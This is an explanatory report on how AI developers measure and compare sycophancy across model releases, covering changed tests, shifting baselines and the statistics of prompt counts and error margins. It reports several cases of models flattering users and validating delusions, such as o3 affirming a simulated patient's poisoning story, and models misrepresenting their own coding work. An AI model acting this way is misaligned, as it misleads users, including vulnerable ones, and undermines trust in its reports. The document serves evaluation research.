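For one sycophancy measure in the card, Anthropic kept the method from the Claude Sonnet 3.7 card so that the figures would be consistent. It ran classifiers over the models' reasoning during training and found sycophancy in 0.03% of outputs for Opus 4, against 0.01% for Sonnet 3.7. Using the same method makes the comparison fair, although both rates are tiny and reasoning in training is very different from an ordinary conversation.

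For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic built a suite of five sycophancy tests, each scored on single replies. Language models generated the prompts for four of them. People wrote the prompts for the fifth, a smaller test covering users with severe mental illness or delusional thinking. The suite drew on known failures, such as praising terrible business ideas, agreeing that everyone lives in the Matrix and inventing bugs in correct code because the user asked for a fix. This card was also the first of the three to include a sycophancy score from Anthropic's audit. Sonnet 4.5 did much better than earlier models on both the model-generated and human-written tests, and in the audit.

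In May, the audit found very little of concern in the Claude 4 models, yet in September Anthropic reported dramatic improvements over its previous models. Both accounts may be right, because a harder or more targeted test can reveal faults that an easier one misses. But the May card has no audit score, so readers can't tell how much of the contrast comes from the change in test. The September claim is still more credible than this history suggests, because Anthropic ran the earlier models on the new tests and quite different methods gave consistent results.

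| | Claude 4 (May 2025) | Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Opus 4.8 (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sycophancy tests | Long conversations, repeat of the 2023 experiment | Five sets of single-reply tests | No section of their own |
| Sycophancy in the audit | Checks without a published score | Score from 0% to 100% | Score up to 10 |
| Seed instructions | Not stated with the results | About 400 | About 1,300 |
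| Investigator | Not named with the results | Based on Claude Opus 4.1 | Mythos Preview and a variant of Opus 4.7 |
| Grading model | Not named with the results | Claude Opus 4.1 | Not named with the results |
| One-line definition | None | Unprompted excessive praise or validation of bad ideas | Same |

The sycophancy scores in the last two cards aren't comparable, even though both cards use the same one-line definition and the score out of 10 can be multiplied by ten to match the other scale. The later audit has more than three times as many seeds, new investigators and new kinds of scenario, including work on real computers. The grading instructions may also differ. Anthropic says that the grading model for Sonnet 4.5 worked from a fuller prompt than the published list, and that prompt could have changed without any change to the one-line definition.

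Character scores have an even shorter history. The Opus 4.8 card has eight character metrics, such as warmth and intellectual depth, and none of them is among the 18 metrics in the main audit list for Sonnet 4.5.

Anthropic says it used the same version of the audit for Opus 4.8 as for Mythos Preview, with 23 added scenarios about undermining the company and its safety work. Strictly, any addition creates a new version, but this one hardly affects the sycophancy score. Scenarios about sabotage give little occasion for flattery, and even if all 23 scored the maximum of 10 instead of zero, they would raise an average over 1,300 scenarios by only about 0.18.

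Investigators can now also insert new system messages in the middle of a conversation, a feature introduced with Opus 4.8. This change is harder to assess. If older models didn't support the feature, investigators had one more way to influence the new model than they had with older ones.

### Petri's move from 111 seeds to 346

Petri, an open-source tool related to the audit, also has more than one version. In the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic reported results from a pre-release version with 111 seed instructions. Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o4-mini, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro served as investigators. The same four models and Claude Opus 4.1 graded the transcripts.

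In the public release that followed, Anthropic tested 14 models on 111 seed scenarios and scored them from 0 to 1. It defined sycophancy as putting agreement with the user ahead of accuracy, or praising and validating too much. This definition is broader than the audit's because it clearly covers a model that drops a correct answer under pressure. Anthropic called the results "very provisional" and said 111 scenarios were too few to explore many unusual cases.

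Anthropic includes results from version 3.0 in the Opus 4.8 card. This version has about three times as many seeds, and the pre-release run used none of its investigators or graders. Its definitions only roughly match those of the internal audit, so "sycophancy" may also mean something different in each.

The early scores are also so low that a few new seeds could change them. On Anthropic's chart, Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest sycophancy score, at about 0.007, and the highest scores were a little under 0.04. An average of 0.007 over 111 seeds totals less than 0.8. If each seed counted once, adding one scenario in which the model flattered the user without restraint would more than double the average.

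Comparing a 2025 Petri score with one from version 3.0 is therefore a poor way to measure progress. But Petri is public, so outsiders can make the missing comparison themselves. They can run version 3.0 on Sonnet 4.5 for as long as Anthropic offers the model, or run the original seeds on a new model with the original graders, if those graders are still available.

### OpenAI's score after GPT-5

OpenAI's record is harder to follow. The GPT-5 card reported the scores of 0.145 and 0.052 in a separate section on sycophancy. The GPT-6 Astra card's contents list has no sycophancy section, and its sections on model safety, health, hallucinations and alignment give no sycophancy rate.

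Some of the tests in these sections measure behavior related to sycophancy. OpenAI simulates long conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance on the model, and reports the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies. A message could flatter the user and still comply with those policies. OpenAI also tests how often models misrepresent their own work on coding tasks, which is a form of dishonesty but doesn't necessarily please anyone.

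The closest thing to a sycophancy test is OpenAI's "Health Queries: Patient Opinion", in the section on monitoring. It appears to add the patient's own opinion to a medical question, and OpenAI says this shifts the distribution of Astra's answers. Many sycophancy tests try to catch a model giving way to a user's opinion. But OpenAI uses this test to check whether a second model can detect the opinion's influence by reading Astra's reasoning, so the published result is how well the second model does. OpenAI has presumably recorded how the answers changed, and publishing that would tell readers more about sycophancy than anything else in the section.

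This evidence doesn't prove that OpenAI dropped the GPT-5 measure, which could appear in an appendix, in one of the cards between GPT-5 and Astra, or in the company's internal tests. To confirm that OpenAI kept it, readers would need a later table that compares GPT-5 and its successor using the same prompts and grader, not just a new sycophancy figure.

### Four tests that hardly agree

Syco-bench offers some evidence of how much a change of test can distort a comparison, even when both tests are described as measuring sycophancy, because it runs four sycophancy tests on the same models. They measure how far a model sides with the user over a friend in an argument, how far its position follows the user's, whether it favors an idea because the user had it, and whether it plays along with delusional statements.

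Models differ substantially on each test, but a model's score on one test is generally only weakly related to its score on another. A model that rarely takes the user's side against a friend may still go along with delusions. If a developer replaced a test of the first behavior with a test of the second, its model could rise or fall in the rankings without having changed.

Syco-bench suggests that sycophancy may consist of several fairly independent habits, or that some of the tests may not match what people mean by the word. Noise is a third possibility, since two unreliable tests of the same habit will also correlate weakly. Whatever the cause, a fall in sycophancy on one test might not have shown up on another. A fall on several different tests is much stronger evidence, so Sonnet 4.5's improvement on both the single-reply tests and the audit counts in its favor.

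### Good reasons to change a test

Developers often have to change a test because the old one no longer works, so it would be unfair to assume that every new test is meant to make the new model look better.

A test becomes saturated when models do so well on it that they have almost no room to improve. Anthropic says this is happening to its simple harmful and harmless requests, since Sonnet 4.5 wrongly refused only 0.02% of the harmless ones. It still finds them useful for spotting when a model gets worse, but has put more effort into ambiguous requests and longer conversations. For the same reason, OpenAI retired two prompt injection tests, which use hidden instructions meant to hijack a model. A sycophancy test on which every model scored below 1% would be similarly unhelpful for telling them apart.

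Realism is another reason to change a test. If the tested model can tell that a scenario is artificial, keeping it for continuity gives a misleading result. Anthropic's filter made its audit less comparable with earlier ones, but the higher rate of misbehavior it revealed was probably closer to the truth.

Leaked prompts can make a test unreliable. Anthropic found that the training data for Opus 4 included about 150,000 published transcripts from one of its safety experiments. An early version of the model repeated details from the experiment's fictional setting, including a chicken company called Jones Foods. Anthropic removed most of this behavior with further training, but concluded that it could no longer rely on related tests for Opus 4. It now adds machine-readable markers to the transcripts it publishes so that developers can filter them out of training data.

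Freezing a test forever would therefore be a poor rule. Developers can keep results comparable with little extra work by reporting both the old and new tests when they make a change, as OpenAI does in the Astra card. It is replacing two of its three biological design tests with three new ones, but it reports the old two one last time alongside the new ones. It also gives Astra's results on both the old and updated versions of some alignment tests. The same approach would work for sycophancy, provided the developer publishes the old model's scores on both versions before retiring the test or the model.

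## Choosing the earlier model and expressing the change

Even with the same test, the developer has to choose which earlier model to compare with the new one. This is usually the direct predecessor. Choosing an unusually sycophantic version instead, or a model from several releases back, would tend to make the improvement look bigger.

The earlier model's name may not identify the version. By May 2025, a year after launching GPT-4o, OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, all under the same name. ChatGPT users had therefore used several versions of GPT-4o by the time OpenAI withdrew the flattering one.

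### The GPT-4o that OpenAI compared with GPT-5

The flattering update had done well in fixed-prompt tests and a small A/B test, though some expert testers had doubts. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and judged the A/B test by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. People often like a model that agrees with them, so a more sycophantic model can do well on all of these. OpenAI had also begun using the thumbs ratings as a reward in training, so the A/B test partly checked whether the model had learned what the training rewarded. Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting these tests over the experts' impressions, and OpenAI called the launch the wrong decision. An A/B test is evidence about sycophancy only if the developer measures sycophancy in it, as OpenAI later did for GPT-5.

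When OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, it compared the new model with "the most recent GPT-4o model" and gave no date or version number. This baseline was almost certainly the version from before April 25, which OpenAI had restored. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a GPT-4o update on March 27, the flattering update on April 25 and its reversal on April 29. The last change they list before GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o was on May 12, when OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system instructions so that it would call the image tool when users wanted a picture. An unlisted change is less likely because OpenAI had promised in May to announce even subtle updates.

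Suppose the withdrawn version had scored 0.30 on the same prompts (an invented figure). The drop to gpt-5-main's 0.052 would then have been 83% from that baseline, compared with 64% from the actual baseline of 0.145.

Outsiders can no longer repeat the comparison. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a study of the movement to keep GPT-4o, outside developers could use the ChatGPT version as chatgpt-4o-latest until OpenAI removed it on February 17, 2026. The newest dated version of GPT-4o is from November 2024, before the March 2025 update, so a researcher who runs that version as "GPT-4o" is testing a different model from the one in the GPT-5 card.

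### Baselines that move, and baselines further back

GPT-5 has also changed without a change of name. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of AI chatbots, compares test results for GPT-5 from mid-August 2025 with results from early October. In August, the model showed roughly ten times as much negative behavior as positive. By October, it showed roughly ten times as much positive behavior as negative. GPT-4o's results were about the same on both dates, so a change in the test probably doesn't explain the reversal. A later model could look much better than the August GPT-5 but no better than the October one.

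If a developer compares a new model with one from several releases back, the reported change includes the progress made by the models in between. For example, if three successive models each cut the sycophancy rate by 30%, the third model's rate is 66% below the starting point. The developer could report that 66% reduction for the third model, even though it improved on its immediate predecessor by 30%.

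Comparing each model only with its direct predecessor can hide a gradual rise. If the rate rises by 8% with each release, every comparison might fall within the margin of error, yet after four releases the rate would be 36% higher. Developers could catch this by also reporting results for one older model that they keep as a fixed reference.

### Relative and absolute change

Developers usually announce a reduction as a percentage of the old rate, which is a relative change. The absolute change is the difference between the two rates, in percentage points. A fall from 10% to 3% and a fall from 0.10% to 0.03% are both relative falls of 70%, but in 100,000 replies the first removes 7,000 sycophantic replies and the second removes 70. The smaller change is also much harder to measure, since testing the old model on 1,000 replies would produce only about one sycophantic reply.

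The percentage change also depends on whether the developer counts successes or failures. In a late 2025 post on user well-being, Anthropic reports how often its models responded appropriately to single messages that clearly involved a risk of suicide or self-harm. The rate was 97.2% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 98.6% for Claude Opus 4.5. Appropriate responses rose by 1.4 points, while inappropriate responses halved, from 2.8% to 1.4%. In longer conversations on the same subject, appropriate responses rose from 56% to 86%, so failures fell by 68%, from 44% to 14%. The relative falls of 50% and 68% look fairly similar, but the absolute falls are 1.4 points and 30 points. Readers can work out both because Anthropic published the rates for each model.

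### OpenAI's 65 to 80%

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an update to GPT-5 had led to 65 to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's desired behavior in sensitive conversations. These included conversations involving self-harm or suicide, severe mental health symptoms such as psychosis, or signs of emotional reliance on ChatGPT. The undesired behavior overlaps with sycophancy because it includes affirming beliefs that have no basis in reality, but it is a broader category.

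OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) puts the fall in ChatGPT's failure rate in live traffic at 65% for mental health, 65% for self-harm and about 80% for emotional reliance. OpenAI gives no starting rate for any of them. It estimates that about 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, but these percentages count users rather than ChatGPT's failures.

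The Australian Psychological Society converts the 0.15% into about 1.2 million people a week. If ChatGPT had given bad answers to 10% of them before the update, a 65% fall would cut that number from 120,000 to 42,000. If it had given bad answers to 1%, the number would fall from 12,000 to 4,200. Either would be a worthwhile improvement, but the first would leave ten times as many people still getting bad answers.

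OpenAI does publish levels for its fixed tests, each with more than 1,000 difficult conversations.

| Fixed test | Compliant, August 15 version | Compliant, October 3 version | Fall in failures | Reported fall in live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 27% | 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 94% | About 80% |

These levels can't replace the missing live ones because, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the mental health and emotional reliance tests concentrate on cases that existing models did not yet handle well. The main safety benchmarks in the Astra card also concentrate on such cases.

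The live figures compare the update with its direct predecessor, the GPT-5 of August 15. That day, OpenAI announced in a post reproduced by Dataconomy (2025) that it was making GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier". Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* quotes the rest of the post, in which OpenAI says internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. The post contains no numbers, and the addendum has no results for the original GPT-5 of August 7, so readers can't check whether part of the October improvement reversed an effect of the August change.

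OpenAI used GPT-4o as the baseline for another set of figures. Clinicians rated between 507 and 677 responses in each area and found 39% fewer undesired responses than with GPT-4o for mental health, 52% fewer for self-harm and suicide, and 42% fewer for emotional reliance. These falls are smaller than the ones against the August GPT-5, although an older baseline would normally give a larger fall. The clinicians may have rated harder conversations than those behind the live figures, or applied different standards. The August GPT-5 may also have handled these conversations worse than GPT-4o. Scoring all three versions on the same test would show whether it did.

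### Anthropic's 70 to 85%

In its well-being post, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 each scored 70 to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on both sycophancy and encouragement of user delusion in its automated behavioral audit. Anthropic adds that it had previously considered Opus 4.1's rates of sycophancy very low, but it doesn't give absolute rates for any of the models, and it notes that the accompanying chart shows only relative performance.

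Opus 4.1 is the direct predecessor of Opus 4.5 only. Sonnet 4.5 replaced Sonnet 4, and its sycophancy rate may have fallen less from Sonnet 4 than from Opus 4.1. In tests that summer, Anthropic found extreme sycophancy toward deluded users to be especially common in Opus 4, and it saw only moderate progress on sycophancy in Opus 4.1.

Percentages cause a further problem with trait scores, because the result depends on where the scale starts. Suppose a grader marks transcripts from 1 to 10, with 1 meaning no sycophancy at all, and the average falls from 1.5 to 1.1. Dividing the fall of 0.4 by 1.5 gives 27%. But a model with no sycophancy would still score 1, so the old model was only 0.5 above the minimum and the new one is 0.1 above it. Measured from the minimum, the fall is 80%. (For the same reason, 20°C is not twice as warm as 10°C.) The calculation that takes the minimum into account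 is:

fall = (old score − new score) ÷ (old score − lowest possible score)

It gives the same answer whether the marks run from 1 to 10 or from 0 to 9.

This allows a rough check on Anthropic's claim. On an unadjusted scale from 1 to 10, the new model can't score below 1, so a fall of 85% would require an old score of at least 6.7, which isn't very low. Anthropic therefore probably used a scale that starts at zero or subtracted the minimum before calculating the change. If Opus 4.1 had averaged 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the highest sycophancy score in Petri's first public results, an 80% fall would have brought its average down to 0.008.

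Anthropic also gives absolute figures for sycophancy, which are less encouraging. It took older conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic and had the new models continue them as if the earlier replies were their own. Haiku 4.5 corrected course appropriately 37% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Opus 4.5 10%. Anthropic sees a trade-off between warmth and pushing back. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which could feel excessive to users, and it reduced that tendency in Opus 4.5.

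Opus 4.5 wasn't necessarily sycophantic in the other 90% of conversations. Anthropic didn't select the conversations for bad replies, so some may have contained little to correct. Anthropic also gives no result for Opus 4.1 on this test, so it's unclear whether the new models had improved.

### The same users and topics for both models

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), which found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations, gives enough detail to estimate how far a change in topics can move a live rate. Of the roughly 38,000 conversations Anthropic sorted by topic, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance. Claude was sycophantic in 25% of the relationship conversations, so these contributed about 3 points of the overall 9%. The rate across all the other topics must have been about 6.8%.

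Suppose a new model is less sycophantic both on relationships and on everything else, but relationships have grown to 30% of the conversations. The new model's figures here are invented.

| | Relationships | Other topics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, 12% relationships | 25% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| New model, 30% relationships | 22% | 6.0% | 10.8% |
| New model, reweighted to 12% relationships | 22% | 6.0% | 7.9% |

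The overall rate rises from 9.0% to 10.8% even though the model has improved in both groups. Applying the old mix of topics to the new model's results gives 7.9%, which shows the improvement. Anyone can do this calculation if the developer publishes the rate and the share of conversations for each topic.

An A/B test avoids most of this problem, but a comparison of traffic before and after a release does not. For example, when OpenAI began rolling out GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT, only people on paid plans could use it, so a comparison with an earlier default model would have compared paying users with a mix of paying and free users. Users' own choices can also skew a comparison. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* recounts that OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August 2025 after users protested against its removal. The people who went back to it probably liked its warmth, and may have encouraged more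 of it than other users did.

OpenAI doesn't describe an A/B test behind the 65 to 80% reductions, and it changed more than the model that autumn. It had been sending messages with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models. With the October 3 update, it began sending them to GPT-5 Instant instead when users had picked the automatic setting or a non-reasoning model. GPT-5 Instant may therefore have received a different set of sensitive conversations after the update. For self-harm, OpenAI links the 65% fall to both the improved model and additional safeguards. It is unclear how much of the fall came from the model alone.

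Users' reactions to each model can still skew an A/B test. In Anthropic's study, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations where people pushed back and in 9% of those where they didn't. A franker model may provoke more pushback and so face more pressure to give way.

Developers can keep the topics fixed by replaying old conversations. To estimate rates of disallowed content, OpenAI took conversations broadly representative of GPT-5.4 Thinking's traffic and had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each. The same method would work for sycophancy, though the new model would be continuing conversations that its predecessor had shaped.

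Anthropic used a harder version of this method in its guidance study. It replayed conversations, submitted by users as feedback, in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic. In the relationship conversations, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic chose these conversations to be difficult, so halving the 25% rate from live traffic would not give a valid estimate for Opus 4.7 in ordinary relationship conversations.

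### Comparing one developer's models with another's

OpenAI's 65 to 80% reduction and Anthropic's similar 70 to 85% reduction don't show whose models are less sycophantic. A developer that cuts its rate by 80%, from 20% to 4%, still does worse than a rival that has stayed at 3%. Comparing the developers requires giving both companies' models the same test.

Anthropic did this in June and early July 2025, in the joint exercise with OpenAI. It ran its behavioral audit on OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini and on its own Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Versions of Opus 4 played the users and graded the conversations, almost always without seeing which model they were grading. Anthropic found that the models from both companies praised simulated users too much and sometimes validated what appeared to be delusions. In the delusion cases, a model typically pushed back at first and became encouraging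 after a few turns. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were especially prone to this.

Anthropic's summary says sycophancy was a problem in every model except o3, but the section on sycophancy describes familiar forms of it in every model. In one example, o3 had a system prompt that encouraged empathy, and a simulated cancer patient suspected an oncologist of poisoning them. o3 kept validating the story as it grew to include multiple murders and organized crime. Both statements can be true if o3 did this rarely, and a rate would have shown whether it did.

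Anthropic calls its set of 250 seed prompts fairly arbitrary and says that "absolute values are not meaningful", but that clear differences between models generally reflect perceptible differences in behavior. A reader can therefore accept that one model was clearly more sycophantic than another in these scenarios, but the scores don't support expressing the gap as a percentage.

The test conditions also differed between models, even though every model got the same seeds. Anthropic had built its tool-handling software for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with it in about 6% of transcripts. Anthropic doesn't believe this substantially altered the sycophancy results. It ran the Claude models without extended thinking, whereas o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models. It also tested the models without the extra instructions and filters that ChatGPT can add, so the results may not carry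 over to ChatGPT. Anthropic said it was looking for broad impressions of each model's behavior, not precise comparisons.

The results were also soon out of date. GPT-5 was not available during the tests, but OpenAI had released it twenty days before Anthropic published the results on August 27, 2025. Any claim to have the least sycophantic model should therefore include the date of testing. Anthropic does this when it says its 4.5 models did better on Petri's sycophancy measure than every other frontier model at the time of testing, in November 2025.

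## Working out whether there were enough prompts

OpenAI hasn't published the number of prompts behind its sycophancy scores (0.145 for GPT-4o, 0.052 for gpt-5-main and 0.040 for gpt-5-thinking), so nobody outside the company can calculate how precise they are. Readers can still calculate how many prompts each comparison would need and judge whether OpenAI is likely to have used that many.

The calculations treat the prompts as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar prompts, as Miller (2024) recommends for language model tests in general in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. The pool is imaginary, but the assumption is useful because readers want to know how the models would compare on other messages of the same kind, not only on the ones OpenAI picked.

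The formulas also assume that the prompts are independent, which often isn't true. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found that a score on 100 math problems varied more than three times as much when the problems came from 10 templates instead of 100. For now, we also assume that the grading model gives one yes-or-no verdict per prompt.

### The margin of error for one model

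The standard error describes how far a measured rate typically lands from the rate in the whole pool:

SE = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the measured rate, written as a number between 0 and 1, and n is the number of prompts. The 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × SE

The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, the bell curve, in which 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard errors of the center.

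If OpenAI used 200 prompts per model, the standard error for GPT-4o would be √(0.145 × 0.855 ÷ 200), or 0.025, and the margin of error would be 0.049. The interval would run from 9.6% to 19.4% for GPT-4o, from 2.1% to 8.3% for gpt-5-main, and from 1.3% to 6.7% for gpt-5-thinking.

The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so halving it takes four times as many. With very large samples, the margin is very small. If Anthropic's 9% sycophancy rate in guidance conversations comes from all of the roughly 38,000 conversations it sorted by topic, the margin is only 0.3 percentage points, and the classifier's mistakes probably matter far more.

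Readers who take margins from a chart should check what its error bars show. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, complains that AI companies usually draw bars of one standard error in each direction, if they draw any. Such a bar contains the true value only about 68% of the time, so readers need to roughly double its length to get a 95% interval. Anthropic's audit charts for Opus 4.8 already show 95% intervals.

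### The margin of error for a difference

To compare two models, A and B, combine their standard errors:

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

The 95% interval is the difference between the two rates, plus or minus 1.96 times this standard error. If the interval excludes zero, the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level.

With 200 prompts per model, the difference between GPT-4o and gpt-5-main is 0.093, give or take about 0.058, so it is unlikely to be due to luck in the choice of prompts. The difference between gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking is 0.012, give or take about 0.041, so either model could be the less sycophantic one.

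| Assumed prompts per model | GPT-4o minus gpt-5-main | gpt-5-main minus gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.093 ± 0.115 | 0.012 ± 0.082 |
| 200 | 0.093 ± 0.058 | 0.012 ± 0.041 |
| 1,000 | 0.093 ± 0.026 | 0.012 ± 0.018 |
| 5,000 | 0.093 ± 0.012 | 0.012 ± 0.008 |

If the grader gave one yes-or-no verdict per prompt and all three models answered the same prompts, we can work out the minimum number of prompts from the scores, because each score is a whole number of replies divided by the number of prompts. The smallest number of prompts that gives all three scores, rounded to three decimals, is 173, with 25, 9 and 7 sycophantic replies. A test with 200 prompts can't produce 0.052, since 10 replies would give 0.050 and 11 would give 0.055, so 200 is only a convenient round number here. With 173 prompts, the first difference would be 0.093 ± 0.062, which still excludes zero. Since 173 is the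 minimum, the improvement over GPT-4o is statistically significant on these assumptions however many prompts OpenAI used. This calculation doesn't work if the grader could give partial marks or if OpenAI averaged several replies to each prompt.

A difference can clearly exclude zero and still be imprecise. OpenAI calls gpt-5-main "nearly 3x better" because its score is 0.36 times GPT-4o's. To get an approximate 95% interval for this ratio, multiply and divide it by

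exp(1.96 × √((1 − p_A) ÷ (n × p_A) + (1 − p_B) ÷ (n × p_B)))

where exp is the exponential function, and p_A and p_B are the two rates. With 200 prompts, this factor is about 1.98. The ratio could then be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.71, which means that gpt-5-main could be 1.4 times better or 5.5 times better. With 2,000 prompts, the range would narrow to between 2.2 and 3.5 times.

Checking whether two error bars overlap is a cruder test, because bars can overlap slightly even when there is good evidence of a difference. If one model scores 12% and another 6% on 200 prompts each, their 95% intervals (7.5% to 16.5% and 2.7% to 9.3%) overlap, yet the interval for the difference, 0.4 to 11.6 points, excludes zero. Bars that don't overlap are good evidence of a difference. Arawjo notes that even when two 95% bars just touch, a difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

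### How many prompts a test needs

An interval is calculated after a test has been run. To decide beforehand how large the test should be, a developer considers its statistical power, the probability that it will detect a difference of a given size. Researchers commonly aim for 80%.

The required number is larger than the intervals suggest. If GPT-4o and gpt-5-main scored exactly 0.145 and 0.052 on 77 prompts each, the interval would just exclude zero. But even if the true difference is 0.093, chance will make the measured difference smaller about half the time, so a test with 77 prompts would miss the improvement about half the time. For 80% power, the number of prompts per model is

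n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)) ÷ (p_A − p_B)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, which looks for a difference in either direction. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%.

It takes about 160 prompts per model to detect the difference between 0.145 and 0.052, and about 4,800 to detect the difference between 0.052 and 0.040. OpenAI could easily have had enough prompts for the first comparison. Few developers write 4,800 prompts for a single trait, so the card's figures aren't enough to conclude that gpt-5-thinking is less sycophantic than gpt-5-main.

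The number of prompts needed rises steeply as a trait becomes rarer. Kaur calculates that detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,670 prompts per model in a two-sided test, or 3,679 in a one-sided test that looks only for a fall. The formula gives the same two-sided answer, and the table shows its rounded results for other starting rates.

| Old model's rate | To detect a fall of 25% | To detect a fall of 50% | To detect a fall of 80% |
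|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 900 prompts per model | 200 | 60 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 430 | 130 |
| 5% | 4,200 | 900 | 280 |
| 1% | 21,800 | 4,670 | 1,460 |

Existing public tests are often too small for the bottom row. Kaur simulated eight safety test suites, assuming that the rate fell from 1% to 0.5%. AdvBench, which has 520 harmful requests, had a power of 22.6%, and the largest suite, which has 2,100 questions, had 59.3%. Reported sycophancy rates are often closer to 8% than to 1%, and when Kaur assumed a starting rate of 8%, half of the suites had enough power.

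*FIGS* (2026), a benchmark for sycophancy in longer conversations, has 390 pass/fail scenarios. If two models each attempted every scenario once, the benchmark would have about a 76% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 10% and 5%, but only about a 45% chance if the rates were 5% and 2.5%. It would therefore work reasonably well for comparing a fairly sycophantic model with a much better one, but poorly for ranking two good models.

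Developers can spare readers these calculations by reporting the smallest difference their test could reliably detect. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a study of whether AI agents leak private information, reports that its main test, with 117 cases, could detect a difference of 11.7 percentage points with 80% power, and that a smaller test, with 50 cases, could detect a difference of 17.2 points. A similar figure beside a sycophancy score would show readers which differences in the table are too small for the test to detect reliably.

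The formula also applies to the 69% fall in sycophancy that OpenAI reports among free users in live traffic. If 10% of GPT-4o's replies were sycophantic, OpenAI would have needed to grade about 200 replies from each model to detect a fall of that size. If only 1% were, it would have needed about 2,100, and at 0.1% about 21,600. OpenAI has more than enough traffic for any of these samples, but it had to choose how much to grade.

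### When the figure is an average score

OpenAI's wording doesn't make clear whether its grader could give partial marks. If 0.145 is an average of scores between 0 and 1, the margins and sample sizes above are upper limits. Squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger, so the average of the squared scores can't exceed the average score, m. The variance of the scores is the average of their squares minus m², so it can't exceed m − m², or m(1 − m), which is the variance of yes-or-no results with the same average.

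For scores, the standard error is s ÷ √n, where s is the standard deviation, or spread, of the individual scores. Yes-or-no results averaging 0.052 have a standard deviation of about 0.22. If gpt-5-main's average instead came from many low scores that differed only slightly, the standard deviation could be much smaller. If it were 0.05 for both models, 200 prompts would give a difference of 0.012 ± 0.010 between gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking, which would be significant. The gap is uncertain both because it is small and because OpenAI doesn't publish the standard deviations.

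Miller points out that Meta's report on its Llama 3 models used the yes-or-no formula even for tests with partial marks, which errs on the side of caution because it tends to make the intervals too wide. Scores on a scale from 1 to 10 need the general formula, which requires the standard deviation, so readers need the developer to publish either that or the interval itself.

### Comparing the models prompt by prompt

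When both models answer the same prompts, Miller recommends calculating the difference for each prompt and then averaging these differences. This removes much of the variation that arises because some prompts elicit flattery from almost any model and others from almost none.

Suppose two models answer the same 200 prompts. The old model is sycophantic on 24 of them (12%) and the new one on 16 (8%). Treating the results as two separate samples gives a difference of 4 points, give or take 5.9, so the test seems inconclusive. The paired results show more:

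| Invented results for 200 prompts | New model sycophantic | New model not sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| Old model sycophantic | 15 | 9 |
| Old model not sycophantic | 1 | 175 |

The models behaved the same way on 190 prompts. On the 10 where they differed, the new model did better 9 times. If the models were equally sycophantic, a split of 9 to 1 or worse in either direction would happen only about 2% of the time, the same as for 10 tosses of a fair coin. The standard error for paired yes-or-no results is

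SE of the paired difference = √((d − D²) ÷ n)

where d is the share of prompts on which the models differ (0.05 here) and D is the difference between their rates (0.04). The result is 4 points, give or take about 3, which excludes zero.

Pairing helps much less if the models fail on different prompts. Suppose both models had been sycophantic on only 2 prompts, while the old model alone failed on 22 and the new one alone on 14. The rates would still be 12% and 8%, but the margin would again be 5.9 points. Two models that seldom disagree can be told apart at a smaller difference than two that disagree often, according to *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of tests in which AI systems answer questions about videos.

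In practice, models tend to fail on similar questions. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models' question scores on popular tests, where 1 is a perfect correlation. If the scores of gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking were correlated to the same degree, detecting the gap between them would take roughly 1,500 to 3,400 prompts instead of 4,800. The correlation may be different for sycophancy, though, especially if training fixed one model's failures on only some kinds of prompt.

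Readers can't work out the correlation, r, from two average scores. If the developer publishes it, they can calculate the paired standard error as

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

Miller asks developers to publish the differences between models, along with their standard errors and correlations. Pairing the results by seed instruction might improve precision only modestly in Anthropic's audit, because the investigator writes different messages to each model.

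Miller shows how this can change a comparison between two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on a coding test and 2.7 points on a test of grade-school math in several languages, while Galleon leads by 2.5 points on a harder math test. Dreadnought wins more tests, but neither of its leads is significant, and the coding test has only 164 questions. Only Galleon's lead, measured on 5,000 questions, is significant, with a paired interval of 1.2 to 3.8 points.

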